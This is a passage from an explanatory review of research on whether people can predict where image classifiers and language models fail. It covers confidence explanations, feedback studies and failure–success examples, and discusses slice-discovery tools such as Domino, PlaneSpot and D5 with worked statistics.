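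People do not always defer to a confident model. Capiola, Harris and colleagues found in *Are you sure about that?* (2025) that people mostly trusted image classifiers less when the classifiers combined high confidence with low accuracy, and worked more slowly and less accurately with them. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were lies, with the help of a fictitious AI. The more confident the AI was, the more participants departed from its judgement, especially when it called a statement a lie. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying, but that reluctance would not apply to labelling a photograph of a glove.

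### Explaining the confidence itself

All of these experiments measured whether people followed or believed an output. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing a mental model, because participants were asked to predict the model's confidence.

Their method starts with a case *x* and looks for an altered case *x*′ that gets the same label with a different confidence. It minimises

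‖*x* − *x*′‖ + |*U*(*x*′) − *T*|

The first term is the size of the change, weighted by how much each feature normally varies. *U* is the confidence and *T* is a target, such as 45%. The altered case's confidence must fall on the other side of the target from the original's. In one example, the model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earned less than $50,000. If the person had been a manager, the model would have made the same prediction with 30.1% confidence. The two cases resemble a confident output beside an unsure one, except that software has altered only the occupation.

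Le and colleagues ran the experiment twice with 90 people each time, once on incomes and once on which employees would leave a company. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of three groups. One group saw a table of altered cases, another saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature, and the third saw no explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions on which of three people the model would be most confident about. They gained one point for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one.

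Both kinds of explanation improved these predictions and raised trust in both experiments (*p* < 0.005, with effect sizes *r* above 0.41, where researchers usually call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the table and the graph. But the group without explanations saw no confidence figures, so the result combines the effect of seeing the figures with the effect of seeing what changes them. People could also consult the explanation while they answered. Being able to predict where a model will be confident also doesn't mean being able to predict where it will be right.

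In the employee data, job levels appeared as numbers, and many participants wrongly assumed that confidence rose steadily with the level. This assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 mistakes that Le and colleagues classified among people who used the table for features of that kind. Others looked for the nearest example. One participant had seen high confidence at a daily pay rate of 400 and chose 247 over 200 and 201 because it was closest to 400, although lower pay meant higher confidence. A user who sees a few failures and successes could make the same mistake by matching a new photograph to the most similar old one without asking what the model responds to.

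The definition of confidence could also mislead people. Le and colleagues defined it as the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a score of 30.1% means that the model gave its answer a probability of about 65%. A user who reads the score as the chance of being right would conclude that the model is probably wrong.

### Guessing why the model was unsure

Harris and colleagues studied how people interpret unexplained low-confidence errors. They randomly assigned 130 people to supervise one of two classifiers that labeled photographs as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to correct a grid of 15 photographs. Five labels were wrong, all with a yellow border indicating confidence below 80%. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors on squirrels and other small mammals, for which the classifier had no label.

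| | Errors on other animals | Errors on cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of how clear the model's process was (out of 5) | 3.18 | 2.85 |
| Errors corrected per round (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.57 |
| Time per correction | 9.1 seconds | 9.6 seconds |

People felt they understood the process better when the errors were on other animals (*p* = 0.039, a fairly small effect). Their comments suggest this was because they had a clear hypothesis about where the classifier fails. They wrote that it did well on cats and dogs but poorly on anything else. Harris and colleagues had already told them this in the instructions, though, so the yellow borders may only have confirmed it.

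The participants who saw errors on cats and dogs had to come up with their own explanations. They suggested the lighting, the angle and the breed, and some said they did not know how the model worked. They also corrected slightly more errors and took longer over them, possibly because they looked more carefully. Harris and colleagues did not test these explanations.

Both groups saw confidence labels, so the experiment cannot show what the labels added. The labels were also unrealistically good, since they marked every error. Many participants still kept checking the green-bordered photographs. With the invented classifier, this checking would be worthwhile, because 36 of its 76 errors would have a green border.

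## Do people predict a model better after seeing its failures and successes?

Participants in Harris and colleagues' study had ideas about why the classifier made mistakes, but nobody tested those ideas. One way to do so is to show a person a new photograph and ask them to predict the classifier's output before seeing it. Someone with a good mental model of the classifier should usually be right.

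Researchers call this measure simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they know the model's output for one input and predict its output for an altered version of that input. Failure prediction is simpler because the person only has to predict whether the model will be right.

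*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted a prediction as successful only if it matched the species the model chose for a photograph of a bird, even if the model was wrong. A bird expert who named every species correctly could therefore score badly if the model made many mistakes.

Many studies of explanations measure how well people perform a task with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this can hide what people have learned about the model. For example, someone who cannot answer a question may use a language model's answer even though they know it is probably wrong. Correct predictions can also hide a mistaken belief about how a model decides. A user who wrongly thinks a model recognizes baseball by bats and gloves will still predict its output correctly for every ordinary baseball game.

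### The score to beat

If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who knows nothing about it can score 90% by always guessing "correct". Let *a* be the share of cases the model gets right, *h* the share of its failures that the person foresees, and *f* the share of its successes for which they wrongly predict a failure. Their score is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

This is higher than *a* only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 60% of the time, the person must predict failure more than 1.5 times as often when the model fails as when it succeeds. If the model is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be more than nine. People can therefore know something about where an accurate model fails and still score worse than someone who always guesses "correct".

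Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving failures and successes equal weight. It is the average of *h* and 1 − *f*, so anyone who gives the same answer every time scores 50%.

### Fifty examples with feedback

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) measured how well people could predict a model before seeing it work. The model answered questions about photographs, such as "How many people are there?", by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. The researchers told 88 people only that the model was an AI trained to answer questions about images. These people then guessed whether it would answer each of 1,000 questions correctly.

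People correctly predicted whether a model's answer would be right 59.88% of the time, while always predicting a correct answer would have scored 61.52%. Their balanced accuracy was 54.24%, slightly better than chance at telling failures from successes. They predicted success for 75.46% of the questions. These figures imply that they foresaw about 30% of the failures and wrongly predicted failure for about 21% of the successes. They were especially optimistic about counting questions, which such models answered badly.

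The researchers then tested whether people improved with experience. Each participant saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 photographs. For the first 50, some participants learned after each guess whether the model had been right. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports the same results with some further tests.

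| | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.29% (always "correct") | 31.43% (its most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Both groups went through all 100 photographs, so the gain of 13.09 percentage points in failure prediction comes from learning which answers were right and wrong. Participants saw failures and successes one at a time, in no particular arrangement, and the researchers did not test pairs. The comparison in the 2017 paper was also small, with 28 people across both kinds of prediction.

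The gain may also overstate how much people learned about individual photographs. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the photographs for one question and 30% for another. Always guessing "correct" scores 60% across the two. A person who notices the difference between the questions can score 80% by guessing "correct" for the first and "incorrect" for the second, without knowing which photographs the model gets wrong. The 58.29% baseline does not account for this strategy.

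People's predictions of the model's exact answers are better evidence, because the simple rule for predicting these already uses the most common answer to each question. People who got feedback beat that rule by almost 20 points. For example, they learned that the model answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, and that it judged the number of people from the general layout of the scene.

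In a variation on this test, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed another 14 people groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer, and asked them to guess that answer. These people did much better in training than people who saw single photographs (68.7% against 49.3%), but worse in the test on single photographs (41.6% against 51.1%). The researchers suggest that looking for what a group had in common kept people from noticing patterns in individual images. The groups shared an output and did not contrast failures with successes, but users of a tool that pairs failures with successes may also find the examples easy to interpret and still predict new cases badly.

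### Confidence scores and attention maps

Some participants also saw one of three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, a map of the image regions and words it gave most weight to, or a heat map made with Grad-CAM. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the explanations with feedback, without feedback, and during training only. None made a statistically significant difference to either kind of prediction.

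People may have had little to learn from the confidence bars. When the researchers predicted failures using a cut-off on the model's confidence in its top answer, they were right 60% of the time, barely better than always guessing "correct". A small neural network that used the model's probabilities for all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained information about failures, but a person could not have read it off five bars. The result is weak evidence about confidence labels that separate right from wrong answers well.

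The researchers also tried the tasks themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

### The baseball photographs again

People do not always improve with feedback. Glasgow and colleagues describe an experiment by Bos and colleagues (2019) in which people did not learn to predict an image classifier's performance over several trials. They tended to assume that the classifier saw images much as they did.

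In the 2022 follow-up study of the baseball classifier, 149 participants saw three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's, and then saw the classifier's actual label. In the second and third blocks, about half of the participants also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours in a row beneath it. The researchers found these neighbours by reducing each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map and measuring the distances between points.

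The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so always guessing "correct" would have scored 14.

| Average score out of 20 | Single photographs | With neighbours (blocks 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Block 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Block 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

In the last block, seeing the neighbours raised people's scores by an average of 1.5 points (*p* < 0.0001). But these people scored only 0.3 points more than they would have by assuming that the classifier was always right. A person's score in this test is 14, plus the errors they foresee, minus the successes they mistake for errors. People who saw single photographs must therefore have mistaken, on average, 1.2 more successes for errors than the number of errors they foresaw. Even after feedback on 40 photographs, 12 of which the classifier had mislabelled, they would have scored higher by assuming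 that it was always right.

The researchers had chosen difficult photographs. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time across the whole collection, so always guessing "correct" would be even harder to beat in ordinary use.

The researchers picked photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so a soccer match might appear above several baseball games. They did not present the neighbours as cases the classifier had got right or wrong, so these were not failure–success pairs. People did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's label, which suggests they used the neighbours as a hint about that photograph. A final block without neighbours would have shown whether people had also learned something they could use without the neighbours.

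Seeing neighbours unexpectedly made participants worse at labelling the photographs themselves. In the first block, participants who would later see neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. With neighbours on the screen, their accuracy fell to 92.4% and then 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that seeing an image in the classifier's context can change how people perceive it. Participants may also have confused their own label with the classifier's, since they gave one straight after the other. Either way, a tool that puts similar photographs side by side should state the true label of each one.

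Participants' comments varied as much as their scores. People who saw neighbours wrote more about the classifier and less about the details of each photograph. One of the less accurate participants wrote that only "my confusion" had changed over the experiment.

### Failures and successes on one screen

The display closest to a set of failure–success pairs is in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 64 people with a technical background whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Above each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images, chosen by their distance in the network's embedding. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these images, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in three. The researchers hoped that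 contrasting the successes with the failures would help people understand what caused them.

The experiment did not test whether seeing failures and successes improves people's predictions, because all the participants saw the same examples. The four groups differed only in whether the examples came with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the network's output, and whether they came with the network's scores for each class. People who saw the maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (*p* = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference, much like the confidence bars in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment.

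These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. The network was right on only six of the 14 photographs, so a participant who always guessed "correct" would have scored 43%. It reported the animal in ten photographs, including four where there was none, so a participant who always guessed "it will report the animal" would have scored 71%. Participants could not have known these proportions in advance.

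A better test is whether people could tell the network's hits from its misses when the animal was in the picture. They predicted a miss for 36.7% of the photographs in which the network missed the animal, and for 20.6% of those in which it recognised the animal. They had some sense of which photographs were difficult, but still expected the network to succeed on most of those it failed. Every participant saw the examples, so it is unclear whether this sense came from them.

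When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, because there was little evidence of the animal to show. A map can show what the network responded to, but not what was missing from the image, such as grass in a photo of a shop window.

In their trial, Mozannar and colleagues also showed participants contrasting cases, but they scored participants' answers and written lessons instead of asking them to predict failures.

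### Explaining a failure after it happens

Two other studies started from cases the model had got wrong. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a program tries to recognise what people draw. When the program failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw normative examples, which were other people's drawings of the same thing. Some saw comparative examples, which were similar-looking drawings of other things.

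In a study by Cai and colleagues, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinion of the program, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations. The study measured how users felt about the program, so it doesn't show which examples would have helped them predict its next mistake. An informative display may lower a program's ratings by revealing its limits. The examples came from the training data rather than from drawings the program had recognised, so neither kind paired a failure with a success.

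*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) tested how well people could predict an image classifier's output, but showed them only failures. Online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, were told that the classifier had mislabelled it, and chose which of five labels they thought it had given. The other four labels were random, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heat maps of the photograph, made by three methods.

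In the first experiment, workers with the maps were right 73% of the time, compared with 81% for workers without them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed both problems by showing the same 200 photographs to two separate groups of workers.

| Type of error (second experiment) | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
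| Object looks like something else | 112 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Classifier goes by the surroundings | 18 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Classifier goes by part of the object | 44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Classifier labels another object in the picture | 20 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| "Correct" label is itself wrong | 6 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| All | 200 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The maps significantly lowered people's accuracy overall and for the first two types of error. An example of the second type is a bathroom that the classifier labelled "shower curtain" although it had no curtain. A user who believes that a classifier looks for bats and gloves needs to understand this kind of mistake. The small gains for the third and fourth types were not significant.

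The high scores without maps come partly from the study's design. If a classifier mistakes one kind of dog for another, a worker who knows nothing about the classifier can still easily spot the wrong label among four random ones, because it names a dog that looks like the one in the picture. The maps may have drawn workers' attention away from this overall resemblance. Shen and Huang themselves suggest that the maps may be inaccurate, especially where the classifier fails, or that a heat map may be a poor way to convey the information.

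### Why some errors can be learned

Feedback helped people predict the question-answering model much more than it helped them predict the baseball classifier. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the question-answering model's errors were more regular. It was poor at counting and often named the most prominent colour in the picture.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how the regularity of errors affects what people learn. Participants decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so participants could do well only by learning where Marvin failed, which the paper calls its error boundary. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and checking the object independently earned nothing. Accepting the advice therefore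 paid only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on that kind of object.

In one version, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One participant's choices show how they worked this out. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant began to check small red circles but kept accepting advice on small blue ones until more losses taught them to check those too. After one last mistake, on a small red circle, the participant checked small circles of every colour and made the best choice each time.

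This participant had to combine several failures to find the right rule, because each one alone suggested a rule that was too narrow. The participant also needed to see successes, in this case correct advice on large circles and small squares, to know that both size and shape counted.

Two properties of the errors affected how well people did:

- **Simplicity:** people earned more when one combination of features described the errors, such as "red and square", than when two did, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They also generally earned less when the objects had more features to consider.
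- **Consistency:** people learned the rule if Marvin was always right outside the error region, even if it was wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside, although the less consistent errors were harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% outside, the share of people making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs probably contributed to the second result. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the region earned 4 cents each time if Marvin was always right there, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) if it was wrong 15% of the time. In the second case, people who avoided the advice altogether gave up very little, so some may have done so out of caution rather than confusion.

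Bansal and colleagues showed people failures and successes one after another, with feedback, and did not test showing them in pairs, side by side. Pairs might help people learn a simple rule, because seeing a small circle next to a large one directs attention to size. They would help less when errors are scattered on both sides of the boundary, because a randomly chosen failure may be one of the exceptions.

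Errors that follow a consistent pattern can also look random to people. If a classifier fails on slightly blurred photographs and users do not notice the blur, a blurred photograph and a sharp one will look the same to them but get different labels. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the information available to the person and to the system. Showing more failures would not fix it unless the tool also pointed out the blur.

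### Predicting language models

A user can try only a tiny fraction of the kinds of question a language model handles. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from what they have seen. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the same model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 types of task.

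Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that were likely to change them. They then trained software on the responses to predict when people would revise an estimate. For new pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one. People learned little about how the model would do on advanced chemistry from seeing it answer a basic question about colours correctly, but a wrong answer made them doubt that it would do well.

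That fits earlier work on surprising errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people thought a system was less accurate when its errors were on easy tasks rather than hard ones. A surprising failure may therefore lower people's overall opinion of a model without helping them predict where else it will fail.

Successes can mislead people too. In one example, Llama-2 70B, a language model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a soccer player held after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong. A user who saw the two puzzles as a failure–success pair would learn not to rely on the model for such puzzles, but might not find any difference between them that explained the error.

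Vafa and colleagues also estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. If users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. If they required 99% certainty, it matched them worst, because it led people to expect too much, but the scores at that threshold differed very little, ranging from 0.379 to 0.392. The estimates came from software that imitated people's judgements, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

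Each participant in this study saw one answer, right or wrong, before revising an estimate. The study therefore shows what people infer from a single case, but not whether seeing a failure and a success together would correct those inferences.

Other recent experiments track people's beliefs over a series of answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analyses 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI's answer was right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) fixes the AI's accuracy at a different level for each of three tasks to test whether beliefs formed in one task carry over to the next. These ratings don't measure whether people can predict specific failures, because someone could correctly learn that an AI is right 70% of the time without knowing which answers will be wrong.

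### Teaching the failures in words

The clearest gains in predicting a language model's failures come from a study that described those failures to people. Stringham and colleagues repeated the experiment in which IntegrAI's training had not improved people's scores on multiple-choice questions, but this time they measured how well people predicted the model's failures. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them written descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting when the model would fail (*p* = 0.0009, with a large effect size of 0.88).

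The training was therefore effective by one measure, though it seemed useless by the other. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without the training, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with one.

The gains were also uneven. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. These figures are based on only about 27 answers each, on average. The researchers think that people applied some descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Showing people a few examples of questions that each description did and didn't fit might have prevented this, but the study did not try it.

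Cabrera, Perer and Hong reached a similar result with a larger group in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). They ran three tests, on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, with 225 participants in total, and told people how accurate an AI was on particular subsets of the data. These descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate, and helped people notice the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

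Both studies gave people a hypothesis about where the model fails, so they only had to apply it. People who see a failure–success pair have to come up with the hypothesis themselves.

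## Are the hypotheses drawn from errors true?

After comparing the missed glove in the shop window with the recognised one at the ballpark, a user might hypothesise that the classifier misses baseball equipment when there is no grass in the picture. This explains the two photographs but may not hold for others. To test it, the user has to collect new photographs of baseball equipment without grass and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on baseball photographs in general.

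### Measuring the gap

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, express this comparison as a performance gap. For a model *f*, a set *D* of images that all belong to one class, and the group Φ of those images that fit the user's description,

Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy on *D* − accuracy on Φ

They count a hypothesis as correct if the gap is larger than their threshold of 0.2, or 20 percentage points. In their example, the model is right on 33% of the images that fit the description and 70% of images overall. The gap is 0.37, so the hypothesis counts as correct. If the model had been right on 60% of the matching images, the gap would have been 0.10 and the hypothesis would have counted as wrong, even though the model would still have done slightly worse on those images.

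Because *D* includes the group itself, the formula understates the problem when the group is large. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of baseball photographs with grass and 50% of those without. The gap is 0.27 if a tenth of the photographs have no grass, so the hypothesis passes, but it falls to 0.15 if half have none, and the hypothesis fails even though the classifier behaves the same way.

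The photographs used to test a hypothesis should be new because a tool that looks for failures returns an unrepresentative sample. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* describes a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A tool that returns only the other 10% could lead the user to believe that the model always fails on such photographs.

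There also have to be enough photographs. An accuracy measured on 15 photographs has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, and one measured on 40 has a standard error of up to 8. If a group's true gap is close to the threshold of 0.2, its measured gap could easily fall on either side.

A large gap supports a hypothesis about where the model fails, but not necessarily one about why. Photographs without grass are often taken indoors, so the user would still need to edit the grass in or out to test whether it matters.

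### The same errors with different successes

Suppose the classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 baseball photographs, and 80 of the 100 it misses show a person. A user who looks only at the misses may conclude that people in the picture cause trouble. Whether this is true depends on the photographs the classifier got right. Here are two invented collections with the same errors:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
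|---|---|---|
| Missed photographs with people | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Correctly labelled photographs with people | 720 of 900 | 120 of 900 |
| Accuracy with people | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy without people | 90% | 97.5% |
| Performance gap for "with people" | 0 | 0.30 |

In collection A, most of the misses show people because most baseball photographs do. In collection B, people are rare in the photographs but common in the misses, so the hypothesis is correct. In general,

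error rate in the group = overall error rate × (group's share of the errors ÷ group's share of all cases)

For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, a gap above 0.2 means an error rate above 30% in the group. The feature that defines the group must therefore be more than three times as common among the errors as in the whole collection. A failure–success pair can suggest a hypothesis, but it contains only two cases, so it cannot show how common the feature is among the errors or in the collection.

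### Software that groups the errors

A slice is a subset of the data, ideally one that a person can describe in words. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices on which a model does badly, without anyone having to guess them in advance. They cluster the inputs by both their similarity and the model's errors on them.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who have not yet been treated and most need the diagnosis. Hospital records may not list which X-rays show a drain, so nobody can simply look up the models' accuracy for patients with and without one.

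Their algorithm, Domino, has three steps:

1. It turns each input into an embedding that also covers text. For photographs it uses CLIP.
2. It fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predicted labels.
3. It averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

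In the second step, the fit of an input to cluster *j* is proportional to

P(*j*) × P(*z* | *j*) × [P(*y* | *j*) × P(*ŷ* | *j*)]^γ

Here *z* is the embedding, *y* is the true label and *ŷ* is the predicted label. A higher γ produces clusters whose examples share the same type of error, such as false negatives, while a lower γ produces clusters whose examples look more alike.

PlaneSpot, the algorithm from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, reduces the classifier's embedding to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and clusters the result. It then ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so large, error-prone clusters come first.

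To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings in which they knew the weak slice. In some, a subclass was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong, or the correct label was correlated with something else, as collapsed lungs are with drains. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the name of the slice or a synonym in about 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice.

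Domino's clustering was less successful on the correlated slices, which are closest to the case of a classifier that relies on grass. A much simpler method, which only sorted photographs by true and predicted label, did better than Domino on these slices.

PlaneSpot's developers compared it with Domino on models with planted weaknesses. PlaneSpot recovered 88% of these in artificial images and 48% in photographs, compared with 64% and 38% for Domino. All the methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, and they often merged two into one group. A user who looks for a single theme in such a group may find one that describes neither weakness.

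### What 15 people concluded from the groups

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at these groups form correct hypotheses. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The model's task was to detect objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices per object, 40 in total. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by picking the model's errors at random. Each participant saw 12 of the 60 groups, and three participants saw each group, which produced 180 hypotheses. Participants did not know how each group had been chosen.

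Before seeing the groups of photographs for each object, participants saw 40 random photographs of that object, with a red border around those where the model had missed it. The model found between 58% and 83% of the objects, depending on the class, so on average about 23 to 33 of the 40 photographs would have been correct detections. Participants then saw up to 20 photographs from each group, again with red borders around the errors. They described one kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly, selected the photographs in the group that fitted their description, and rated how hard the description was to write.

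All participants saw successes, but none saw them paired with failures. The experiment therefore tests whether grouping the errors helps, but not whether contrasting them with successes helps.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted, without knowing which method had produced the group or how the model had done on the photographs. They used a written guide, because even a clear description leaves room for interpretation. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the picture had to show a person, with food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth.

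CLIP also tends to rank clear, typical views higher. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. For the main analysis, the researchers therefore compared each group with the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for the object itself. They also tried two other methods.

| Share of correct hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
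|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compared with every photograph of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| As above, with a stricter search for matching photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The main analysis covers the 136 hypotheses for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). The order of the three conditions was the same in every analysis, but the overall share of correct hypotheses ranged from 37% to 68%, so little can be concluded from any one of these percentages.

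The evidence for Domino is also somewhat weaker than it appears from the *p*-value. The statistical test treated the hypotheses as independent, although each group produced three and each participant wrote twelve. The check may also favour Domino, because Domino uses CLIP to group photographs and the researchers used CLIP to find the test photographs.

Still, the result for random errors is a reason for caution when browsing a model's mistakes for patterns. These participants had seen successes and knew the model's accuracy, but about two thirds of the hypotheses they drew from random errors were wrong in the main analysis.

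### A good description can be false

Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random groups. Their descriptions fitted an average of about 13 of the 20 photographs in a slice, compared with 9 in a random group. However, Johnson and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of photographs a hypothesis fitted and whether it was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms.

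For example, an algorithm that looks for groups of similar photographs on which a model makes many errors can collect the few photographs of zebras with people that the model missed. The description "zebras with people" then fits the whole group, even though the model does well on most other photographs of zebras with people.

People also disagreed about what the members of a slice had in common. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms (they agreed, for example, that one showed broccoli on pizza), and all three differed for 30%. Two annotators judged which descriptions were equivalent, and a pair of descriptions counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so, which probably overstates the agreement.

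More than one of the participants who disagreed could be right, because the model may do badly on several overlapping kinds of photograph. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss its different hypotheses for a slice. They also suggest that tools could let users compare photographs inside a slice with those outside it, and show them examples that contradict their hypothesis. Several participants had asked for more photographs, one of them to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

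Newer tools include some way to check a hypothesis. *VISLIX* (2025) is designed to calculate how a model performs on a slice that the user describes in words. *GH-ESD* (2025) also generates the hypotheses automatically. A language model suggests where a vision model might fail, a second model finds the objects that fit each suggestion, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them.

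### Software that describes the difference

A person can compare a few failures and successes, but a model may produce thousands of each. Several systems use language models to describe in words how two large sets differ.

In an early version of this approach, reported in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 samples from two sets of texts and asked it how the sets differed. On 54 tasks, a small version of GPT-3 produced a description similar to a human one only 7% of the time. This rose to 61% after the researchers trained it for the task and added a second model to check each description against more texts, and to 76% with the largest version of GPT-3.

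Their next system, D5, also takes the user's goal into account. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, describe how it works:

1. A language model sees the goal and a few texts from each set, and proposes differences. The system repeats this with other texts until it has 60 hypotheses.
2. A second model judges whether each hypothesis is true of each text.
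3. The system drops any hypothesis that is not significantly more often true of the first set (*p* < 0.001).

The validity of a hypothesis *h* is

*V*(*h*) = share of set A for which *h* is true − share of set B for which *h* is true

If set A contains a model's failures and set B its successes, *V* measures how much more common a feature is among the failures. This differs from the performance gap. In collection B above, *V* for "shows a person" is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67, while the performance gap is 0.30.

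The researchers tested D5 on 300 artificial problems. In each, the two sets differed in one way that was relevant to the goal and in another, more obvious way that was not. For instance, one set might be mostly about sport and the other mostly about art, but the first was entirely in English and the second entirely in French. These are the results with GPT-4 proposing the hypotheses:

| | Best hypothesis after checking | Random hypothesis, no check |
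|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 knew the goal | 27% correct | 8% correct |
| GPT-4 did not know the goal | 15% correct | 5% correct |

Checking the hypotheses more than tripled accuracy when GPT-4 knew the goal, but most answers were still wrong. The problems were designed to be hard, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

The automatic check also tended to exaggerate differences. In one test, D5 compared the errors of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set contained examples that only the first model got right, and the other contained examples that only the second got right. D5 estimated that the sets differed by 24 percentage points in how often they used informal language, such as slang, but human judges put the difference at 8.

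### From the best description to a three-point difference

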